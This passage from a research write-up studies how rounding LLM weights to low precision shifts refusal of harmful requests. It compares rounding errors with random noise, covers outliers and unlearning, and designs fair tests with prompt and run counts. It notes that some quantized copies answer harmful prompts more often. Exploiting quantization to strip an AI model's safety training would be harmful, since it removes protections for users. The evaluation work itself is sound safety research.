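| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, shift | Qwen2.5-3B, rise in loss | Llama-3.2-3B, shift | Llama-3.2-3B, rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored ($a = -1$) | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
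| Half ($a = 1/2$) | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Full (the 4-bit copy) | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Double ($a = 2$) | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |
| Shuffled, average of three | +0.6 | 0.167 | −4.8 | 0.067 |
| Bell-curve noise, average of three | +0.2 | 0.161 | +2.5 | 0.064 |

Across the six random patterns, the average shift was +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, and neither differs significantly from zero. The mirrored errors gave estimates with the opposite sign to those from the real errors. Neither mirrored estimate is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the real copy's estimate. The direction of each shift therefore depends on the pattern of the errors, not on their size alone.

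A first-order approximation describes most of the table. If $s(W)$ is a score for how readily the model complies, then

$$s(W + aE) \approx s(W) + a\,(\nabla s \cdot E).$$

Reversing the sign of the rounding error reverses the change in refusal, doubling the error doubles the change, and the changes from random error patterns average out to zero. In Llama, however, about 3.3 points of the shift did not reverse.

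Random errors can change compliance even when their average effect is near zero. In Llama, the six random patterns caused shifts ranging from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The real errors caused the largest shift in both models, but Kaya ran the full set of controls only where a 4-bit copy had already shifted. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether rounding usually changes refusal more than random noise of equal size.

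Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found that a harmless behavior depended even more on the pattern of rounding error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy of the model told to prefer pandas. When asked for its favourite animal, the trained model gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for control models. They then rounded the weights to 4 bits with two quantizers, HQQ and NF4, whose errors differed in size by only about 4%. HQQ raised the probability to between 61% and 67%, while NF4 lowered it to between 28% and 30%. Shuffling HQQ's errors changed the gap between trained and control models to between 0.22 and 1.58 times its original size.

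When the training text stated the preference openly, the same rearrangements kept the gap between 0.64 and 1.19 times its original size. Refusal training also uses explicit examples, so refusal may behave more like this steadier preference. But training on the number sequences had also changed the weights more, so Masud and Shefa couldn't tell whether the explicit text or the smaller weight change made the preference steadier.

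### What halving the error would do

Halving the rounding error reduced the shift in compliance from 6.2 to 2.7 points in Qwen and from 10.3 to 5.8 points in Llama. This is the best direct evidence that reducing rounding error protects refusal, and it favours quantization-friendly training.

Kaya reduced the size of the rounding errors while keeping their pattern fixed, so the result may not apply to a model trained differently, which has different weights and therefore a different pattern of errors. *QuantiBias* (2026) gives a worst-case bound for such errors, which shows how much the pattern can matter. Suppose a decision depends equally on 10,000 weights and the rounding step is 0.01. Independent errors typically add up to about 0.0029 × √10,000 = 0.29. If every error reaches half a step and pushes the decision the same way, they add up to 50. Halving the step halves both totals, but small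 errors that push the same way can still shift the decision more than larger errors that partly cancel.

The half-size results also show why perplexity is a poor check on refusal. At half the error, Llama's loss rose by only 0.005, or 0.5% in perplexity, but its compliance shifted by 5.8 points. The original model is close to the best predictor of its own replies, so this loss has little first-order change and increases roughly with the square of the error. In the table, each doubling of the error multiplies the increase in loss by about four to eight, while the shift in compliance roughly doubles. If this pattern holds for smaller errors, cutting the error to a tenth would cut the loss increase to about a hundredth but the refusal shift only to about a tenth. A developer who judged the improvement by perplexity would then overestimate how much it had protected refusal.

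Smaller errors should help most with requests that a model refuses firmly. The earlier example of refusal margins uses the same formula as *QuantiBias*, in which a decision with margin $m$ flips with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In that example, the margin initially equaled $\sigma$, and halving the noise cut flips from 16% to 2.3%. If the margin is only a tenth as large, halving the noise cuts flips only from 46% to 42%. Llama already complied with 45% of the adversarial prompts at 16 bits, so many of those prompts may have had narrow margins.

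*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested the same formula on reward models, which score replies during training. In 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of flips occurred in comparisons with margins below twice the noise. The formula was less accurate when Qwen2.5-3B acted as a judge. It predicted that 4-bit rounding would flip 23.6% of the model's decisions, but 37.6% flipped. Many of the flipped decisions had margins three to five times the noise, where a bell curve predicts almost no flips. For refusal itself, Kaya cites a study by Razan and Shivam (2026) in which a noise model also predicted too few flips, although the most weakly held refusals were the ones that broke.

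### Formats with larger errors and smaller shifts

If the size of the rounding error determined how much refusal changes, the formats that damage likelihood most should also shift refusal most. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's results with a supplied opening.

| Format | Bits per weight | Rise in loss | Shift in harmful replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 |
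| Mixed 4-bit and 6-bit | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 |
| Q4_K_M (GGUF) | 5.00 | Not comparable | −1.2 |

MXFP4 had larger weight errors than the default 4-bit format and nearly twice the rise in loss, yet it barely changed the refusal rate. The mixed format had the largest shift, even though it kept some layers at 6 bits. In Llama, MXFP4's larger errors did come with a larger shift, as expected, and refusal fell by 16.0 points on the adversarial prompts. AWQ removed the shift almost entirely (+1.0 points).

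*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that rounding and random noise affect refusal differently. In Llama-3-8B, 4-bit weights raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10.7% to 21.0%, while perplexity rose from 8.28 to 9.03. Random weight noise raised perplexity more, to 13.89, but raised the success rate only to 15.7%. However, Liu and colleagues didn't match the noise to the size of the rounding error, and in Qwen2-7B the 4-bit weights didn't raise the success rate.

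Predicting harmful error patterns from a model's internals would be useful. Kaya measured how far each copy's activations moved along the refusal direction. In both models, the real rounding error moved activations in the direction that the model's behavior suggested. But bell-curve noise moved a copy of Qwen's activations nearly as far in the same direction without a clear increase in harmful replies. The correlation between this movement and compliance was not significant across 15 copies of Qwen and barely significant across 14 copies of Llama.

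### Outliers also affect the pattern

Suppressing outliers can change the pattern of rounding errors as well as their size, at least when activations are quantized to few bits. When an outlier makes many smaller values round to zero, the errors together remove part of the signal, which ordinary noise wouldn't do.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured how the pattern of rounding error affects accuracy on a copying task when its size is held fixed. When they rounded the activations at a single block to 3 bits, models kept only 0.1% of their accuracy. When they kept the size of every error but randomized its sign, models kept 69.5%.

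They then examined the inputs of every linear layer. Without rotation, 4-bit rounding zeroed 93% to 98% of the values entering one type of layer, and those values held 19% to 31% of the input's total squared size. After a full rotation, it zeroed about a fifth of the values, which held only 0.5%. Random noise matched in size to the rotated errors did 0.81 to 1.21 times as much damage to copying as the real errors. So once rotation had removed the outliers, the size of the error predicted damage to copying fairly well.

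Training that prevents outliers should have a similar effect, though Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested only rotation, and on tasks unrelated to refusal. The benefit wouldn't extend to copies like Kaya's, whose activations stayed at 16 bits.

### How a small tuning change passes through rounding

Rounding usually doesn't erase safety training, even though the training often changes each weight by less than the rounding error. A small calculation shows why, using numbers assumed for illustration and not taken from any of these experiments.

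Suppose the rounding step is $\Delta = 0.01$, and safety training raises a weight by $\delta = 0.001$. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, the rounding error has a standard deviation of $0.01/\sqrt{12} = 0.0029$, about three times the change. A weight reaches the next grid point only if it started within 0.001 of the boundary, which is true of one weight in ten. That weight then moves by the full 0.01, while the other nine don't move. The average change after rounding is

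$$\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta + \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{\Delta}\right)\cdot 0 = \delta = 0.001.$$

Rounding therefore preserves the change on average, but the amount varies between weights, with variance $\delta(\Delta - \delta)$ and a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives the same mean and variance for rounding with a random offset.

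The noise matters less when a behavior depends on many weights. Across 10,000 weights whose changes all push the same way, the total change is 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3, or 3% of the total. Across 100 weights, the total change is 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.03, or 30%.

Measurements by Masud and Shefa support this account. After 4-bit rounding, 99.8% of the fine-tuning change remained along its original direction with HQQ and 99.4% with NF4, yet the two quantizers moved the preference in opposite directions. Rounding had also added errors in many other directions, and these can change behavior too.

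Real tuning changes can be much smaller or larger than 0.001. If the rounding error is 9% of the weights' norm, as in Kaya's copies, the assumed change of 0.001 is about 3% of the norm. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning moved released models' weights by about 15% of their norm, while DPO moved them by only 0.01% to 0.1%. In the example, a DPO change of that size would move between 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000 weights to another grid point.

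DPO also changes a model's predictions far more than a random weight change of the same size would. In OLMo-2-1B, DPO moved the weights by 0.085% of their norm, and its effect on predictions was 1,452 times that of a random change of that size, on a measure that grows with the square of the change. A random error of 9% would be about 106 times as large as the DPO change, so its effect on this measure would be roughly eight times that of DPO. This estimate is rough because the measure is designed for small changes, but it suggests that rounding could disturb a model's predictions more than its preference training did, even if rounding preserved the training change on average.

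Some research on unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular information, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) states that weight changes must exceed the step size to show up after rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) states more exactly that a weight must cross a boundary between grid points, and argues that forgotten knowledge returns when most weights don't. In the example, nine weights in ten don't cross a boundary, but the change in the tenth makes up for them.

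Unlearning may still be especially fragile because it often uses very small learning rates. If each weight changes by 0.00001, only about ten weights in 10,000 cross a rounding boundary. The total change is then 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the relative noise is ten times as large as for a change of 0.001 per weight.

### When the average fails

The calculation holds only if the weights are spread evenly between grid points. If they start exactly on the grid, a change of 0.001 is too small to cross the rounding boundary 0.005 away, so rounding erases all of it. This could happen when someone unpacks a low-bit model into 16 bits, fine-tunes it lightly and rounds it to the same grid again.

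It may explain a result from Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to reply in a particular style, which raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 out of 2. Rounding to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, lowered the score to 1.081. Searching for scales that made the rounding error smaller reduced the norm of the error from 48,641 to 28,634, but the style score fell to 0.260, close to its value before fine-tuning, while general ability did not decline.

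Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to rounding, which they say generally tends to pull small changes back toward the base model. However, DeepSeek had released the base weights in FP8, so many of them probably still lay on the FP8 grid after conversion to 16 bits. A search for smaller rounding errors could then have favoured scales close to the original ones, returning the weights to their old values. Their example also starts with a weight on the grid, since 5.0 rises to 5.3 and rounds back to 5. If a weight had instead risen from 5.4 to 5.7, its rounded value would have changed from 5 to 6.

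Training in bf16 without more precise master weights can let rounding erase updates at every step, because each update starts from a weight already rounded to bf16. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports that rounding erased 79% to 99% of the updates at a learning rate of 0.0001.

Weight outliers can also prevent a small weight change from surviving rounding on average. Suppose one extreme weight widens its group's step to 0.2, while the other weights lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The other weights all round to zero before and after a change of 0.001, so the group loses the change completely, except perhaps in the outlier. Without the outlier, the step could be small enough for the other weights to spread over several grid points, and the change would survive on average.

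## Direct tests, and what a fair comparison requires

A direct test needs two chat models with the same data and safety training, one trained to withstand quantization and the other trained normally. Without the second model, nobody could tell what the quantization-friendly training contributed.

### Refusal tests of quantization-friendly models

Such a test won't work on most outlier-suppressed models because they never learned to refuse. Shkolnik and colleagues applied their kurtosis penalty to image classifiers, and Nrusimha and colleagues stopped after pretraining. The 1.4-billion-parameter models that Park and colleagues trained are public, but none had instruction tuning or alignment, according to dmis-lab's accompanying page, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*. A model like that may continue a harmful request with more questions, which is neither a refusal nor an answer.

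BitNet b1.58 2B4T is a chat model that its developers trained partly for safety. Ma and colleagues compared it with five ordinary chat models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmark closest to safety was TruthfulQA, on which BitNet scored 45.31 and the others scored between 38.66 and 46.67. TruthfulQA's questions cover common misconceptions and include no harmful requests. Microsoft warns on the model's download page, *bitnet b1.58 2B 4T*, of harmful output and more frequent errors on questions about elections, but gives no refusal rate. Searches on 4 December 2026 found no independent refusal test of BitNet.

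A refusal rate for BitNet alone wouldn't show whether quantization-friendly training preserves refusal. Suppose BitNet refused 80% of harmful requests and an ordinary model of the same size refused 90%. The ternary weights could be responsible, but so could the safety data, since BitNet's preference examples came from two general public collections, UltraFeedback and MagPie. Any score for gpt-oss in its native 4-bit format would have the same problem. Separating the two explanations would require an otherwise identical 16-bit model trained on the same examples.

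Microsoft's published master weights can't serve as that twin, because BitNet was never trained to run on them directly. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) used 72.4 million tokens of QAT to convert Qwen3.5-0.8B into Cloe, a ternary model similar to BitNet. When they ran Cloe on its unrounded weights, it produced gibberish.

Malik and colleagues tested Cloe on 29 benchmarks, none of which measures refusal or instruction following. They note that Cloe often invents answers to unanswerable questions. A model that fails to decline such questions could still refuse harmful requests.

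Their fine-tuning experiment is more useful here. They trained Cloe and the original Qwen model on the same sentiment-classification examples, and Cloe's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 89.8%, about 4 points below the original's after the same training. Before fine-tuning, Cloe's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 3.1 times the original's, and it had kept little of the original's specialist knowledge. So a badly damaged low-bit model could still learn a simple task nearly as well as the 16-bit original, which is mildly encouraging for safety training at low precision. However, they report only one fine-tuning seed, and classifying film reviews is much easier than deciding which requests to refuse.

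Chen and colleagues' test of LLM-QAT on Llama 2 is still the closest thing to a before-and-after refusal test with QAT, but it had no 16-bit control given the same extra training.

### Churn

Many labels will change for uninteresting reasons in the missing test. The table shows Kaya's results for 562 harmful requests, each supplied with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. A positive shift means more harmful replies.

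| Model | 8-bit replies identical to the original's | 8-bit churn | 8-bit shift (points) | 4-bit churn | 4-bit shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

The 8-bit copies assigned almost the same likelihood to text as the originals, but worded most replies differently. Running the original twice gave identical replies, so the software wasn't adding randomness. Kaya attributes the changes to many of these replies being close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny change in the weights can alter one early token, and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

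A flip rate alone can make changes in both directions look like a loss of safety. Llama's 4-bit copy gave harmful replies to 52 of the 390 requests that the original had handled safely, a flip rate of 13%. But it also safely handled 52 requests to which the original had given harmful replies, so the overall rate of harmful replies was the same.

Much of this churn would happen in ordinary use even without quantization. When Kaya had the models sample words at random, two runs of the 16-bit Llama differed on 18.9% of prompts, and a 16-bit and a 4-bit run differed on 19.4%. A comparison of training methods should therefore use the refusal shift as its main result and report churn only alongside that of an 8-bit copy.

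### A pair of models to start from

The two models should have the same architecture apart from the outlier suppression, the same pretraining data and nearly the same loss. Park and colleagues' two models trained on 1 trillion tokens don't match perfectly, because the ordinary one scored 1.5 points higher before quantization. Some of the smaller runs, on 100 billion tokens, are much closer. The table shows four of the six smaller runs that dmis-lab lists. The last column is perplexity with weights, activations and cache at 4 bits and a rotation inside the feed-forward layers.

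| Public checkpoint | Excess kurtosis | Benchmark average, 16-bit | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 11.4 | About 30,000 |
| Muon | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| Muon, single-scale normalization | 66.69 | 41.8 | 11.2 | 34.1 |
| Full method | 0.04 | 41.4 | 11.2 | 13.5 |

Muon and the full method look like the best pair to compare. They use the same optimizer, their average log-probability per token differs by only 0.018 at 16 bits, and both still work at 4 bits, but their outliers differ greatly. The Adam model is closer to what most developers train, but with this quantizer its 4-bit copy can barely produce text, so its refusal rate would be uninformative. Testing it would require a stronger quantizer such as SpinQuant, which kept the trillion-token Adam model usable.

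dmis-lab also has a checkpoint trained with Shampoo, *OSP-1.4B-100B-Shampoo-SSNorm / model.safetensors*. It is missing from the group's results table, so someone would have to measure its outliers and quality first.

### Safety training and matching

Researchers would then fine-tune both models the same way, on the same examples in the same order, including harmful requests to refuse and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Afterwards, they would have to measure kurtosis and the largest activations again to check that fine-tuning hadn't brought outliers back in the full-method model.

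Before compression, the models being compared should have about the same refusal rate on harmful prompts, and about the same rate on harmless ones. Harmless prompts matter because a model that refuses everything would keep a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts through almost any amount of rounding. Malik and colleagues ran into a similar problem with multiple-choice questions, where Cloe answered "A" 98.6% of the time and scored poorly because "A" is usually wrong. On a set of harmful prompts, refusing is always right, so a model could score 100% even if its answers no longer depended on the prompts.

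Two models can refuse equally often before quantization but by different margins. If one refuses nearly all its prompts firmly while the other only narrowly refuses many of them, rounding would turn more of the second model's refusals into compliance, for reasons unrelated to outliers. Researchers could check for this by measuring the probability that each unquantized model assigns to starting its response with a refusal.

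Researchers should choose the matched fine-tuning checkpoints on one set of prompts and measure the shifts on another, since using the same prompts for both favors checkpoints that did well by chance. In Kaya's data, Qwen3-4B's 4-bit copy complied 10 points more often than the original on 200 development prompts, but the difference shrank to 3.8 points on 400 new prompts and was not significant after correction.

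Testing the view that developers should train at the precision they ship requires a third model. It would start from the same ordinary checkpoint and get the same safety training, but with 4-bit rounding simulated throughout. Since this model has no 16-bit baseline of its own, researchers should compare its refusal rates in the shipped format with those of its 16-bit counterpart.

### Compressing and labelling

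Each finished model needs at least four compressed copies:

- 8-bit weights, as a control
- 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations
- 4-bit weights and activations
- a 4-bit key-value cache with 16-bit weights

A fair comparison should use the same quantizer, settings and any sample text for both models. Perplexity, refusal and over-refusal have to be measured on the same quantized copies, run in the same software.

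Some copies will fail. GPTQ worked on Kaya's Llama model but broke Qwen2.5-3B, raising its loss per token by 9.3, and Kaya excluded that copy. A perplexity limit fixed in advance would keep such failures from counting as evidence about refusal. Subtler faults can also lead a judge to misclassify replies, so the judge needs a separate label for incoherent ones. For example, the MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B ran past the end of its reply and invented a user message in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts.

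People should also check the judge's labels. Kaya's labels agreed with the judge's on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model, but for Qwen2.5-3B the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful and Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Allowing replies longer than 128 tokens should narrow this gap. To save time, Kaya checked every pair in which the judge had labelled the two replies differently, since those pairs determine the shift, and only a random sample of the rest. A larger study could do the same with several annotators who don't know which copy wrote which reply.

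### How many prompts

Let $d$ be +1 if a prompt changes from refused to answered after quantization, −1 if it changes the other way, and 0 if its label stays the same. The average of $d$ is the shift toward compliance. The average of $d^2$ is the churn, because $d^2$ is 1 for every changed label and 0 for the rest. When the shift is small, the variance of $d$ is therefore almost equal to the churn.

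The experiment compares the shifts of two models, A and B. If labels change independently in the two, the variance of $d_A - d_B$ is the sum of their churn rates. With 18% churn in each, as in two of Kaya's three 4-bit copies, that is 0.36. To detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability in a test at the usual 5% level, the number of prompts must be about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(c_A + c_B)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.36}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}140$$

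for a difference of 3 points, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the churn rates. A difference of 5 points needs about 1,130 prompts and a difference of 1 point about 28,000. If both models' labels tend to change on the same prompts and in the same direction, somewhat fewer will do.

Existing prompt sets are much too small for this. With 520 prompts, AdvBench could reliably detect only differences of about 7.4 points or more. Changes in over-refusal are even harder to detect. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit copy received a different label from the original on 15% of them. At that rate, XSTest could detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

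Rewording the same questions wouldn't solve the problem, because labels for different versions of a question tend to change together. SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, includes such reworded versions, and Kaya treated the results as 120 groups when calculating the uncertainty.

### How many training runs

More prompts make the estimate for two particular models more precise, but those models may not be typical of their training methods. Each training run ends with different weights and therefore with its own pattern of rounding errors, and Kaya's experiments showed that the pattern can decide which way refusal moves. If the true shift varies between runs with a standard deviation $\tau$, and there are $k$ runs of each method, the number of runs needed is about

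$$k = \frac{2 \times 7.85\,\tau^2}{\delta^2},$$

even with unlimited prompts. For a difference of 3 points, this gives 7 runs per method if $\tau$ is 2 points, and slightly more in practice because the formula is too optimistic for small samples.

Nobody seems to have measured $\tau$, but Kaya's random-error controls give a rough idea of it. The six shifts in Llama-3.2-3B had a standard deviation of about 5 points. Sampling error from using only 400 prompts would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 2, and subtracting that variance leaves roughly 4.6. At that value, the formula gives 37 runs of each method, which is infeasible for pretraining. In Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation was only 2.1 points, and sampling error could account for most of it.

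The public checkpoints include only one pretraining run for each recipe. Repeating the safety training with several seeds takes little compute and would show how much the result depends on fine-tuning, but not whether another pretraining run with the same method would behave similarly. A study of these checkpoints could therefore detect a large effect in this pair, but a claim about outlier suppression in general would need new pretraining runs.

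### A cheaper test of QAT

Google's Gemma 4 releases would allow a smaller experiment without any training. Researchers could compare an ordinary 4-bit copy of the original chat model with Google's QAT version in the same format. Both copies come from the same model, so subtracting one copy's shift from the other's cancels out the original's labels, and the variance is just the churn between the two copies. If that churn is 18%, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,570 prompts, half as many as before.

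Running Google's unrounded QAT weights at 16 bits would also help separate the effect of the extra training from that of rounding. The result would apply to QAT on a finished chat model, not to suppressing outliers in pretraining.

### What the results would mean

Rounding can make a model refuse more or less often, so the signed difference between two models' shifts in refusal rate can mislead. If one model's rate falls by 5 points and the other's rises by 5, the difference is 10 points, although both moved equally far. Researchers should also compare the average size of the shifts across runs, and treat a rise in over-refusal as a change in behavior even when the score on harmful prompts improves.

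If the optimistic view is right, the outlier-suppressed model's shifts will be closer to zero with 4-bit activations or a 4-bit cache, and its perplexity will rise less. The models should differ little when only the weights are quantized to 4 bits. If the suppressed model did clearly better in that case too, smaller activation outliers would be an unlikely explanation, and it would be worth investigating other effects of its training, such as a flatter loss around the final weights.

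If the suppressed model kept its perplexity but its refusals shifted as much as the ordinary model's, that would be strong evidence for the sceptical view. If its refusals shifted more, despite its better perplexity, that would suggest that suppression had moved the information needed for refusal somewhere more fragile. Either result would have to recur across runs, because a single unlucky pattern of errors could produce it.

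Finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that the methods are equal. Kaya called two copies equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift lay within 5 points of zero. With 3,140 prompts and the churn assumed above, the interval for a difference between two shifts extends about 1.8 points each way, so a limit of 3 points would require an observed difference under 1.2 points. If neither model's refusals changed much in any format, the quantization would have been too mild to test the idea.

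The result would be favorable if the third model's refusal and over-refusal rates were close to the 16-bit twin's, while those of the twin's 4-bit copy drifted away. Researchers could then convert the third model to a different 4-bit format and test it again. If its refusals shifted as much as an ordinary model's, the protection would apply only to the file the developer shipped.
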